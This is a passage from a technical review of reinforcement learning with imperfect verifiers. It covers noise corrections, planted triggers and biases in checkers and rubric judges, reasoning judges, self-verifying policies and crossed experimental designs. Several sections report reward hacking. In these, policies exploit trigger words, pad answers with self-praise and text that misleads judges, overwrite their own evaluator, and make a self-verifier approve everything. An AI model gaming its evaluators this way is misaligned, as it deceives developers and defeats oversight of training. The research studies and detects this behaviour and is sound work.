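With the verifier from the example, an accepted response scores 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A correct response averages $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$ and a wrong one averages 0, as they should. The correction magnifies random variation, by a factor of ten when $J$ is 0.1. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues estimate what the standard deviation would be without errors and divide by that instead.

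They tested the backward correction in Dr. GRPO with randomly flipped rewards. They trained the first two policies in the table on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the others on the harder MATH dataset. Each pair of scores shows the result without the correction, then with it.

| Policy | Clean rewards | $J=0.7$ | $J=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3 | 69.4; 71.2 | 62.2; 68.3 |
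| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7 | 59.8; 71.0 | 50.2; 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9 | 39.7; 43.3 | 34.2; 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8 | 51.0; 51.7 | 52.6; 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2 | 39.5; 45.2 | 24.9; 31.6 |

The correction helped in every case, but removing noise may not be the only reason. When the same pair of error rates is used for all prompts, the correction multiplies every centred reward in Dr. GRPO by $1/J$. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, and lowering the penalty would also do this. The stronger reward might explain why Llama-3.2-1B trained with corrected rewards scored 5 points higher than the policy trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction acts as regularization.

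Correcting for a real reward model's errors requires an estimate of its error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K, about 1,494 examples, and altered the numbers in half the correct answers to create wrong ones. Correcting with the estimated rates added 2.3 to 6.7 points in maths with Dr. GRPO, and 0.1 to 1.5 in programming. If the altered answers are unusually easy to spot, the estimated false positive rate is too low.

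The forward correction needs only the false negative rate $h$. It gives accepted responses a weight of $h$ and rejected ones a weight of $h-1$, so that correct responses average zero and wrong ones average a negative value. In the example, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, which average 0 for a correct response and −0.7, or $-J$, for a wrong one. These weights differ by 1, as the original rewards do, so subtracting the group mean would cancel the correction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which developed both corrections for language models, therefore applies them after GRPO's normalization.

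Gupta and Joshi report that one can estimate a rule-based checker's false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small model. When the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the two corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. The wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiments violate this assumption, and the forward correction gave no consistent improvement on them, even with the true error rates. An average error rate doesn't show which prompts have wrong labels, so the correction can't reverse the update on those prompts. On the database queries, corrected policies remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind policies trained on clean data. Four other modifications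 of GRPO, which changed its clipping, sampling or normalization, did not help consistently on the maths problems either.

### From single verdicts to rubrics

The derivation of $J$ extends to a weighted rubric. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and its own $J_k$, the average centred reward of response $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i-\bar r]=\frac{\sum_k w_kJ_k\,(v^*_{ik}-\bar v^*_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $v^*_{ik}$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and $\bar v^*_k$ is the group's average. If every criterion has the same $J$, the signal shrinks exactly as it does for a single verdict.

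If $J$ varies between criteria, random errors also change their weights. Suppose a rubric for the question about chest pain gives equal weight to advising an ambulance and to being polite, and the verifier has a $J$ of 0.3 on the first criterion and 0.9 on the second. On average, being polite then raises the reward three times as much as advising an ambulance. More training doesn't fix this, because the policy is optimizing a reward with the wrong weights. Dividing each verdict by its own $J$ before averaging would restore the intended weights, but developers would need trusted labels for each kind of criterion to estimate $J$, and the least reliable verdicts would add the most noise.

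Dash and colleagues' checklist results are at least consistent with the simple theory. Training with their smaller verifier, which had a $J$ of 0.59, recovered 69% of the headroom, close to the 73% that Rad and colleagues found at a $J$ of 0.7. However, the two studies used different tasks and policies, and the checklist gives partial credit.

Open-ended tasks seem to tolerate less noise. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general requests with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. When GPT-4o compared the resulting policies, the one trained with the 85% model had a net win rate of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% model, but 25% over the one trained with the 65% model. The 65% model also gave less varied scores, so its lower accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

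The broader evidence covers a limited range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. Random flips also don't reproduce the mistakes a judge makes because of what it reads. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted the test results, Qwen3-8B peaked at 70.4, well below the 81.7 it reached with 40% whole-group flips. The judge predicted a pass for over 90% of the tests that the code passed. The judge's scores kept rising after the policy's true performance had begun to fall, which random errors would not explain.

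## Training under verifier errors the policy learns to exploit

If a judge consistently overrates responses with a certain feature, the policy can earn reward by producing that feature, called the trigger, whether or not the response is good. The judge's scores can then keep rising while the policy gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a verifier's only flaw is that it accepts every response containing the word "certainly", even if the response is wrong. The untrained policy uses the word in 1% of its responses, and GRPO compares 16 responses at a time.

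1. The policy uses the word by chance. About 15% of groups contain at least one such response.
2. The response earns an above-average reward. If it is wrong and three of the other 15 are correct, the group has four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0. The wrong response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct one.
3. The update makes every token of that response more probable, including the trigger.
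4. The policy uses the word more often, more groups contain it, and the cycle repeats.

Random false positives don't start this cycle, because they have no trigger to reinforce.

This is hard to predict from the verifier's average error rate. At the start, its false positive rate is 1% and $J$ is 0.99. Once 95% of wrong responses contain the word, $J$ falls to 0.05, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

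The trigger's starting frequency matters more, because correct answers earn the same reward and compete with it. Let $c$ be the share of correct responses, $t$ the share of wrong responses with the trigger, and $n$ the share that the verifier rejects. In a simplified model where the policy only chooses among these three, following the reward gradient with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt'}\ln\frac{c}{t}=\eta\,n\,(c-t)$$

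where $t'$ is training time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the direction. Whichever is more common at the start pulls ahead, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Learning stops when $n$ reaches zero, with whatever mixture of correct answers and hacks the policy has by then.

The reward doesn't show how that mixture is changing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the same three groups and shows that the accepted share and the hacked share can rise together. If correct responses fall from 20% to 10% and hacked ones rise from 30% to 80%, the average reward increases from 0.5 to 0.9 even though accuracy halves.

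Training reinforces the trigger most strongly on hard prompts, where the policy usually fails and an accepted response therefore beats the group average by more. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite their own evaluator. These policies failed at first and stopped trying, but later tried again and succeeded, most readily when they could earn little reward honestly.

A trigger also spreads between prompts, since the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this with a verifier that accepts the correct answer plus some wrong strings. It keeps the false positive rate fixed, varies how many prompts share the same wrong string, and finds that sharing can either suppress or amplify hacking. In Gupta and Joshi's faulty unit tests, discussed earlier, false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, perhaps because the faults had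 no common trigger.

Researchers disagree about whether hacking arises during reinforcement learning or mostly comes from the starting model. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, 1.2% of the examples used to prepare six models contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without this preparation, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance only stalled. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

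### Planted triggers in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 to observe the whole process. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. The table shows the percentage of 500 test problems solved.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, one attempt | Qwen3-1.7B, 16 attempts | OLMo3-7B, one attempt |
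|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

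Random errors and systematic false negatives slowed learning, but the policy still ended fairly close to the clean run. It could escape the false negatives by changing the layout of its responses. Accepting near misses caused a plateau, because by about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer and the rewards no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. Accepting the word "Certainly" also caused a plateau, while accepting the word "python" caused a collapse.

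The plateau mostly affected how reliably Qwen answered, since it solved nearly as many problems as the clean run when given 16 attempts. Part of its improvement over the untrained model may also come from steadier output. Lowering the untrained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices less random, raises its score from 20.6 to 53.3.

The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of ordinary and mostly correct working. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger:

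$$C=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i^*$$

Here $S$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that response $i$ would get from the exact checker. A negative value means responses with the trigger tend to be worse than the others in their group.

They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time planting a different three-word phrase that the model used in 5% to 15% of its responses before this training. Four of the runs show the pattern.

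| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the policy collapsed with the more common one and ignored the other. With "reason step by", it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Phrases associated with correct answers spread even when they were rarer, because training on those answers also reinforced the phrases, and the policy then reached a plateau. The range of frequencies was narrow and each phrase had only one run, so the results support the general pattern but don't show how common a trigger must be to become dangerous.

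A trigger that the policy never samples does no harm. When the trigger was "python", an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote it during training and learned as if the checker had no errors. When the trigger was a certain response length, which is harder to hit, training was usually only delayed. The policy exploited this error most when the accepted length was around 300 tokens, about as long as its responses would have been anyway.

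Halving the range of accepted near misses, to only those above the true answer or only those below it, lowered the initial error rate but made the outcome worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards systematic over- or underestimates. A developer who chose the checker with the lower initial error rate would have picked the more harmful one.

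Triggers can also work only some of the time. When "python" earned the reward in 80% of cases, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. This may be because ordinary responses earn more than responses with the trigger once the policy solves more than half of the problems. If responses with the trigger are nearly always wrong, they earn about 0.5 on average.

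When one step in ten used the exact checker, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker accepted all these responses, so almost all the learning came from the steps with the exact checker.

The planted triggers were unusually easy to exploit, because one word earned the full reward on every problem. But training against judges with natural weaknesses has produced similar results. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of responses became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted as an answer. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses. Retraining the judge on the exploited patterns prevented these collapses, but a new search found other patterns that it still accepted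 in 9% to 31% of cases. Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrongly credited criteria became more common with a weak verifier but not with a strong one.

### Planted biases in rubric judges

Rubric judges rarely give full marks for a single word, but they may favour certain styles. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias of this kind to a judge's score. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against its rubric, and another checked for a particular feature. The training reward was

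$$r_{\text{biased}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The features were particular words, blessings, praise of the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench.

The policy exploited six of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues defined the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is above 1 if successful responses had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. The last column gives IFBench scores for VerInstruct and HealthBench scores for HealthBench.

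| Dataset and bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, no bias | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, no bias | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

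The policy never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely wrote them in those contexts.

On both datasets, features associated with success spread earlier, as they did in the arithmetic experiments. Self-praise had the weakest association with success and took longest to spread, but it did the most damage. A short test run could therefore miss the most harmful bias. However, the odds ratios are not very stable. For the format bias, the ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. The bias started at step 301, much later than a ratio of 1.01 would have predicted.

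A larger bonus made exploitation start sooner. On HealthBench, the policy began to exploit the word bias at step 133 with $\alpha=0.3$, step 91 with 0.5, and step 70 with 1.0. Reducing the bonus by 70% delayed exploitation by only 63 steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be one reason the delay was short, since if the responses in a group are otherwise equally good, even a tiny bonus determines all of their advantages.

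Once exploitation had begun, its speed depended more on how easily the policy could produce the feature than on the size of the bonus. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the required words every time but produced the three-part format only 66% of the time. In training, the share of responses using the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an auditor, a language model agent that searches the training log for exploitation. It could read prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It first compared early and late responses to find a suspicious feature, then narrowed down when that feature became common. The best version detected exploitation in all six runs. Its estimate of the starting step was off by at most 16 steps in five runs and by 82 in the run with the gradual format bias. General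 coding agents also detected all six, but with larger errors in the starting step. A simpler monitor that looked at each of 16 checkpoints in isolation missed three runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

This is encouraging, but the auditor worked on completed logs, where the exploitation was obvious by the end. A developer who wants to stop a run in time has only the early part of the log. The evaluation also left out the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the auditor raises false alarms.

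### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a more accurate judge protects against this exploitation. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each Qwen3 judge then supplied the reward for policies that trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies' responses.

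The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses (100 is perfect) and how the gold score changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
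| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Larger judges delayed the hacking and let policies reach a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the hacking. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses poorly predicted how well policies trained with it would score. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than the 14B non-reasoning judges did, yet its policies got much higher gold scores.

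Those scores were also hacked. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the judge about the request and the quality of the response. The gold judge accepted this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

The responses also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%, but a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses reached 86.2%. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, so the trick doesn't always transfer.

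One explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learns to fool such a judge also fools the gold judge. Consistent with this, policies trained against the judge that learned to reason without the gold judge's examples fooled that judge but not the gold judge. Liu and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. The amount of reasoning also matters, since judges with shorter reasoning protected less well against exploitation.

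These results show that experiments that use a gold model can miss reward hacking. Normally, a falling gold score reveals the hacking, but here both scores rose, and only reading the responses revealed it. A reference that makes different mistakes from the training judge, such as a rule-based check or a human reader, is more likely to catch it.

### When the policy is its own verifier

The policy can also serve as its own verifier, which removes the need for a second model. Dash and colleagues tried this with their checklist rewards and found that the verifier came to approve almost everything. The policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

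With a separate verifier, the policy can raise its reward only by changing its responses. When the two share parameters $\theta$, there is another way. Let $v_\theta(x,y)$ be the probability that the verifier approves response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient of the average reward then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[v_\theta]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[v_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{write responses that get approval}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta v_\theta\big]}_{\text{approve the responses already written}}$$

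Both parts raise the reward, but only the first can improve the responses. The verifier also starts with the policy's errors, so it tends to be overconfident about exactly the mistakes the policy makes. Using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the verifier produced neither improvement nor collapse, which suggests that shared updates caused most of the damage.

Dash and colleagues added four stabilisers:

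- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each criterion three or eight times, and the reward depends on the share of yes votes.
- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a verifier on responses and criteria with known verdicts, which gives it a standard that doesn't depend on its own opinions.
- **Replay.** It trains on its own recent responses too, labelled by its votes. With eight votes, at least six yes votes make a positive example and at most three make a negative one. Anything in between is left out.
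- **A penalty on approvals.** If a response does not pass its whole checklist, training lowers the probability of a yes on every criterion that received at least one yes vote.

The penalty comes from asking how a verifier should change so that the policy trained on it writes better responses. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy $\pi^*$ follows the $e^{r/\beta}$ formula given earlier, with the verifier's reward as $r$. To make a good response $y^+$ more probable under that policy, the verifier's parameters $\phi$ should move in the direction

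$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi^*(y^+\mid x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r(x,y^+)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

The verifier should therefore approve good responses more and the policy's typical responses less. Raising approval equally for all responses has no effect because the two terms cancel. The penalty approximates the second term but applies only to responses that failed, since lowering approval everywhere would also penalize successful ones.

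After 100 steps, the stabilised versions had all improved on the starting policy.

| Stabilisers | Votes per criterion | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy, before training) | – | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, strong penalty | 3 | 74.77 |
| Labelled examples, weaker penalty | 3 | 75.56 |
| Labelled examples and replay | 3 | 76.27 |
| Labelled examples and replay | 8 | 77.02 |

The best result is a gain of 3.1 points, or about 17 of the 541 prompts, which is about a fifth of what the rule-based oracle gained in 500 steps. Adjacent rows differ by only three to five prompts. Every stabilised version used both labelled examples and the penalty, so the comparison can't show whether either would have been enough alone. The runs were also only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so the stabilisers may prevent the collapse or only postpone it.

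Longer experiments with other self-generated rewards give reason for caution. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward treated the policy's most common answer as correct, and the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Freezing the scorer does not reliably prevent exploitation. One policy exploited a frozen measure of its own confidence by about step 100, while a version of the measure that changed with the policy lasted for 150 steps. Outside information helped more, since correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

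## Separating the two errors by varying criteria and verifier independently

A crossed design can show how much of a learned reward's shortfall comes from the criteria and how much from the verdicts. Researchers train a separate policy for each combination of criteria and verifier, using the same starting policy, prompts and training procedure. Comparing policies that share a verifier but differ in criteria shows the effect of improving the criteria, and the reverse comparison shows the effect of improving the verifier. A further run combines the true criteria with verdicts from a program, so its reward contains neither error.

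The design needs prompts for which the true criteria are known and a program can check whether a response meets them. So it is easiest to run on tasks that don't need a learned reward, and the results may not carry over to the open-ended tasks that do.

### Three sources of criteria and three verifiers

Dash and colleagues have come closest to the full design. They trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, after extra fine-tuning on mathematics and code. Each of their 56,339 training prompts contains one or more constraints of the types that IFEval uses. The dataset lists these constraints separately from the prompt, so the researchers had both the true criteria and programs to check them.

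The checklists came from the initial policy, DeepSeek-R1, or directly from the list of true constraints. The instructions for writing a checklist required every question that a completely correct response must pass and excluded anything merely desirable. Most of the generated checklists had five to eight questions. The main verifiers were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, open models from OpenAI, and one run used the initial policy instead. The verifier judged each question once, and the reward was the share of yes verdicts.

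Dash and colleagues trained all the policies with GRPO, using groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. To save computing power, they compared the policies after 200 steps instead of the usual 500. The table gives each policy's IFEval score, with a dash where there is no reported run. The untrained policy scored 73.89.

| Source of the checklist | Initial policy as verifier | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Rule-based program |
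|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | – | 75.07 | 80.97 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.83 | 82.41 | 84.00 | – |
| True constraints | – | 85.90 | 86.58 | 87.20 |

### What each error costs

With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, the policy trained on R1's checklists finished 4.79 points below the oracle run. Replacing those checklists with the true constraints narrowed the gap by 3.49 points. The remaining 1.30 points appear to come from errors in GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts, since the run with the true constraints used the same criteria as the oracle run.

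| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from R1 checklists to the oracle | 4.79 | 3.20 |
| Recovered by using the true constraints | 3.49 | 2.58 |
| Remaining verifier cost | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| Headroom recovered with R1 checklists | 64% | 76% |
| Headroom recovered with true constraints | 90% | 95% |

By this calculation, criterion error accounts for 73% of the distance with the smaller verifier and 81% with the larger one.

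The 90% figure also suggests that training can work well despite a lot of verifier error when the criteria are right. GPT-OSS-20B had a $J$ of only 0.59, but training on its verdicts still produced 90% of the oracle's gain. Dash and colleagues measured $J$ on IFEval-style constraints, not on R1's questions. The 90% is therefore a better guide to how a $J$ of 0.59 affects training than the 69% from their longer run with R1's checklists, which also reflects criterion error.

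Criteria and verdicts can each ruin training if they are bad enough, and which one is more useful to improve depends on which is currently worse. When the initial policy judged responses against R1's checklists, training produced no gain. Replacing that verifier with GPT-OSS-120B added 10.17 points, about three times as much as replacing R1's checklists with the true constraints. But the initial policy's own checklists recovered only 9% of the headroom with GPT-OSS-20B.

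The two errors also seem to interact. Moving from the 20B to the 120B verifier added 5.90 points with the initial policy's checklists, 1.59 with R1's, and 0.68 with the true constraints. If the effects of the two errors were additive, these three gains would be equal.

One possible explanation is that the larger verifier handles badly written questions better. On true constraints, the two verifiers have almost the same $J$, and they trained almost equally good policies. A question that combines two requirements, such as whether the response mentions Paris and has three bullets, leaves more to the verifier's judgement. But Dash and colleagues did not measure either verifier's accuracy on generated checklists, so this is a guess.

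### The order of subtraction

The calculation above repairs the criteria first and the verdicts second. Let $S(c,v)$ be the score after training with criteria $c$ and verifier $v$, and let $c^*$ and $v^*$ be the true criteria and perfect verdicts. The total distance to the oracle can be split in two ways:

$$S(c^*,v^*)-S(c,v)=\underbrace{\big[S(c^*,v)-S(c,v)\big]}_{\text{criteria}}+\underbrace{\big[S(c^*,v^*)-S(c^*,v)\big]}_{\text{verdicts}}$$

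$$S(c^*,v^*)-S(c,v)=\underbrace{\big[S(c,v^*)-S(c,v)\big]}_{\text{verdicts}}+\underbrace{\big[S(c^*,v^*)-S(c,v^*)\big]}_{\text{criteria}}$$

If the errors interact, the two splits give different answers. The second split requires $S(c,v^*)$, the score after training on generated criteria with perfect verdicts, but no run used that combination.

The missing score, for R1's checklists with perfect verdicts, could change the conclusion. Replacing those checklists with the true constraints added 3.49 points with the smaller verifier and 2.58 with the larger one. If the gain fell further, to 2 points, with perfect verdicts, R1's checklists would score 85.20 with those verdicts. Verifier error would then account for 2.79 points of the 4.79-point gap measured from GPT-OSS-20B, which is more than half, and criteria error for the other 2.

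This gap is hard to fill because a program can't answer all of R1's questions. It can count bullets, but it can't reliably decide whether each one is about Paris. People could, but they would have to give about 300,000 verdicts over 200 steps, with 256 responses per step and six questions per response.

### What else changes with the criteria

Replacing R1's checklists with the true constraints probably also makes verification easier. A constraint such as "does not use the word 'travel'" is either met or not, while a generated question may be vague or combine several requirements. Some of the 3.49 points may therefore come from fewer wrong verdicts. Measuring the verifier's accuracy on R1's questions would show how much, but would require trusted labels for them.

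The true constraints also leave out legitimate requirements that a program can't check. A question about whether the bullets are about Paris belongs in a good checklist, but it can't directly raise the IFEval score and can even lower it. When responses in a group differ on that question, the difference can reduce the checkable constraints' influence on the update. The subtraction then counts a sensible criterion as a criterion error.

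The last step, from the true constraints to the oracle, may change how the reward is scored as well as improve the verdicts. Dash and colleagues describe the oracle run as RLVR, which they define by a pass-or-fail reward, whereas the checklist runs gave partial credit. If the oracle run used a pass-or-fail reward, the 1.30 and 0.62 points also include the effect of that change, which could have raised or lowered the score.

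*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the rule for combining verdicts can also have a large effect. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, a weighted sum gave an appropriateness score of 29.5 and ProRubric gave 45.8, although ProRubric also adds failure clauses. A complete design would therefore vary the combining rule as well as the criteria and the verifier.

### Sampling error

Several of these differences are too small to trust. If each score came from one response to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, a score of 85% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Two policies tested on the same prompts are somewhat easier to compare. If one policy passes and the other fails on 10% of the prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

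By that standard, the 3.49 points gained from better criteria are about two and a half standard errors, and the 2.58 points are just under two. The verifier losses of 1.30 and 0.62 points are within one standard error. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that R1's checklists lower the score, but it can't show that the verdicts lower it once the criteria are right.

However, the scores probably aren't from single responses. An accuracy of 85.90% would mean 464.7 correct prompts out of 541, and the other scores don't correspond to whole numbers either. Each score may average several responses per prompt, or several versions of the IFEval metric. Averaging several responses would reduce the error from random variation in the policy's responses, but not the error from testing on only 541 prompts.

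Neither calculation covers differences between training runs. Dash and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. For each setting, they report the best result from several learning rates, which favours settings whose results vary more. The interaction is particularly uncertain because it depends on four scores, each with its own error.

### Longer training and mathematics

The longer runs used only R1's checklists and the oracle, so they don't allow the same subtraction. The table gives the scores at step 500. The last row comes from a separate comparison in which the starting policy learned to imitate responses written by GPT-OSS-120B.

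| Training | IFEval | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.89 | 87.60 | 35.67 |
| R1 checklists, GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20 | 89.60 | 39.33 |
| R1 checklists, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00 | 90.20 | 40.00 |
| Rule-based oracle | 88.92 | 87.80 | 36.83 |
| Imitation of GPT-OSS-120B | 81.93 | 83.60 | 31.83 |

The shares of headroom recovered, 69% and 74%, were close to those at step 200. The distance to the oracle barely changed with GPT-OSS-20B, from 4.79 to 4.72 points, and grew from 3.20 to 3.92 with GPT-OSS-120B.

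After 500 steps on R1's checklists, both policies still scored lower than the policies trained for 200 steps on the true constraints. This fits criterion error, which stays in the checklists however long training lasts. If the errors only slowed learning, the policies trained on the checklists should eventually have caught up. But the oracle run was also still improving, so a slower policy might not have had time to close the gap.

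Some of the oracle's lead on IFEval may also come from learning the quirks of the rules, since the same kinds of rules determined both its reward and its test score.

Both learned rewards did better than the oracle in mathematics, even though the training prompts contained no maths. R1's checklists may also have covered correctness and completeness, which the rules do not check. The differences are small, though. The larger verifier led by 12 problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and by about one out of 30 on AIME 2024. The result is best read as a warning that the oracle is an upper limit only for the skills it checks.

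### Varying one component at a time

On open-ended tasks, researchers have usually varied only the criteria or only the verifier, or varied each in turn without crossing them. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied each in turn for medical conversations. They trained a Qwen3-4B model with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, where it scored 7.22 before training. GPT-OSS-120B graded every test.

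| Rubrics | Judge during training | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Written with retrieved examples | Qwen3-4B | 13.64 |
| Written with retrieved examples | GPT-OSS-20B | 17.20 |
| Written with retrieved examples | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.89 |
| Written without retrieval | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.69 |

The writer of the better rubrics saw similar medical cases and their expert criteria. Removing those examples lowered the score by 7.20 points, while replacing the best judge with the smallest lowered it by 4.25. No run combined the worse rubrics with a weaker judge, so the table can't show whether the errors interact. There is also no oracle for comparison, so the best combination may still fall far short of what correct feedback would achieve.

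The retrieved examples came from the rest of HealthBench. Wang and colleagues excluded the test cases and filtered out near matches, but the rubric writer could still learn which kinds of criteria HealthBench's physicians prefer. Some of the 7.20 points may therefore come from a closer match to the test rather than from better medical criteria.

A judge of the same size and model family as the policy nearly doubled the score here, whereas in *Soft-SVeRL* the initial policy was useless as a verifier. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two studies used different models, tasks and rubrics. Still, the results suggest that researchers can't judge a verifier's value from its size alone.

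In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) varied only the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and scientific rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues with each of five judges, which read the whole rubric and gave one rating. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. On half of GPQA-Diamond, accuracy ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, averaged over five training runs per judge.

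These ranges measure how much the judges differ, but not the loss common to all of them. If the rubrics lack a requirement or the judges all miss the same errors, all five policies perform worse and the range may stay the same.

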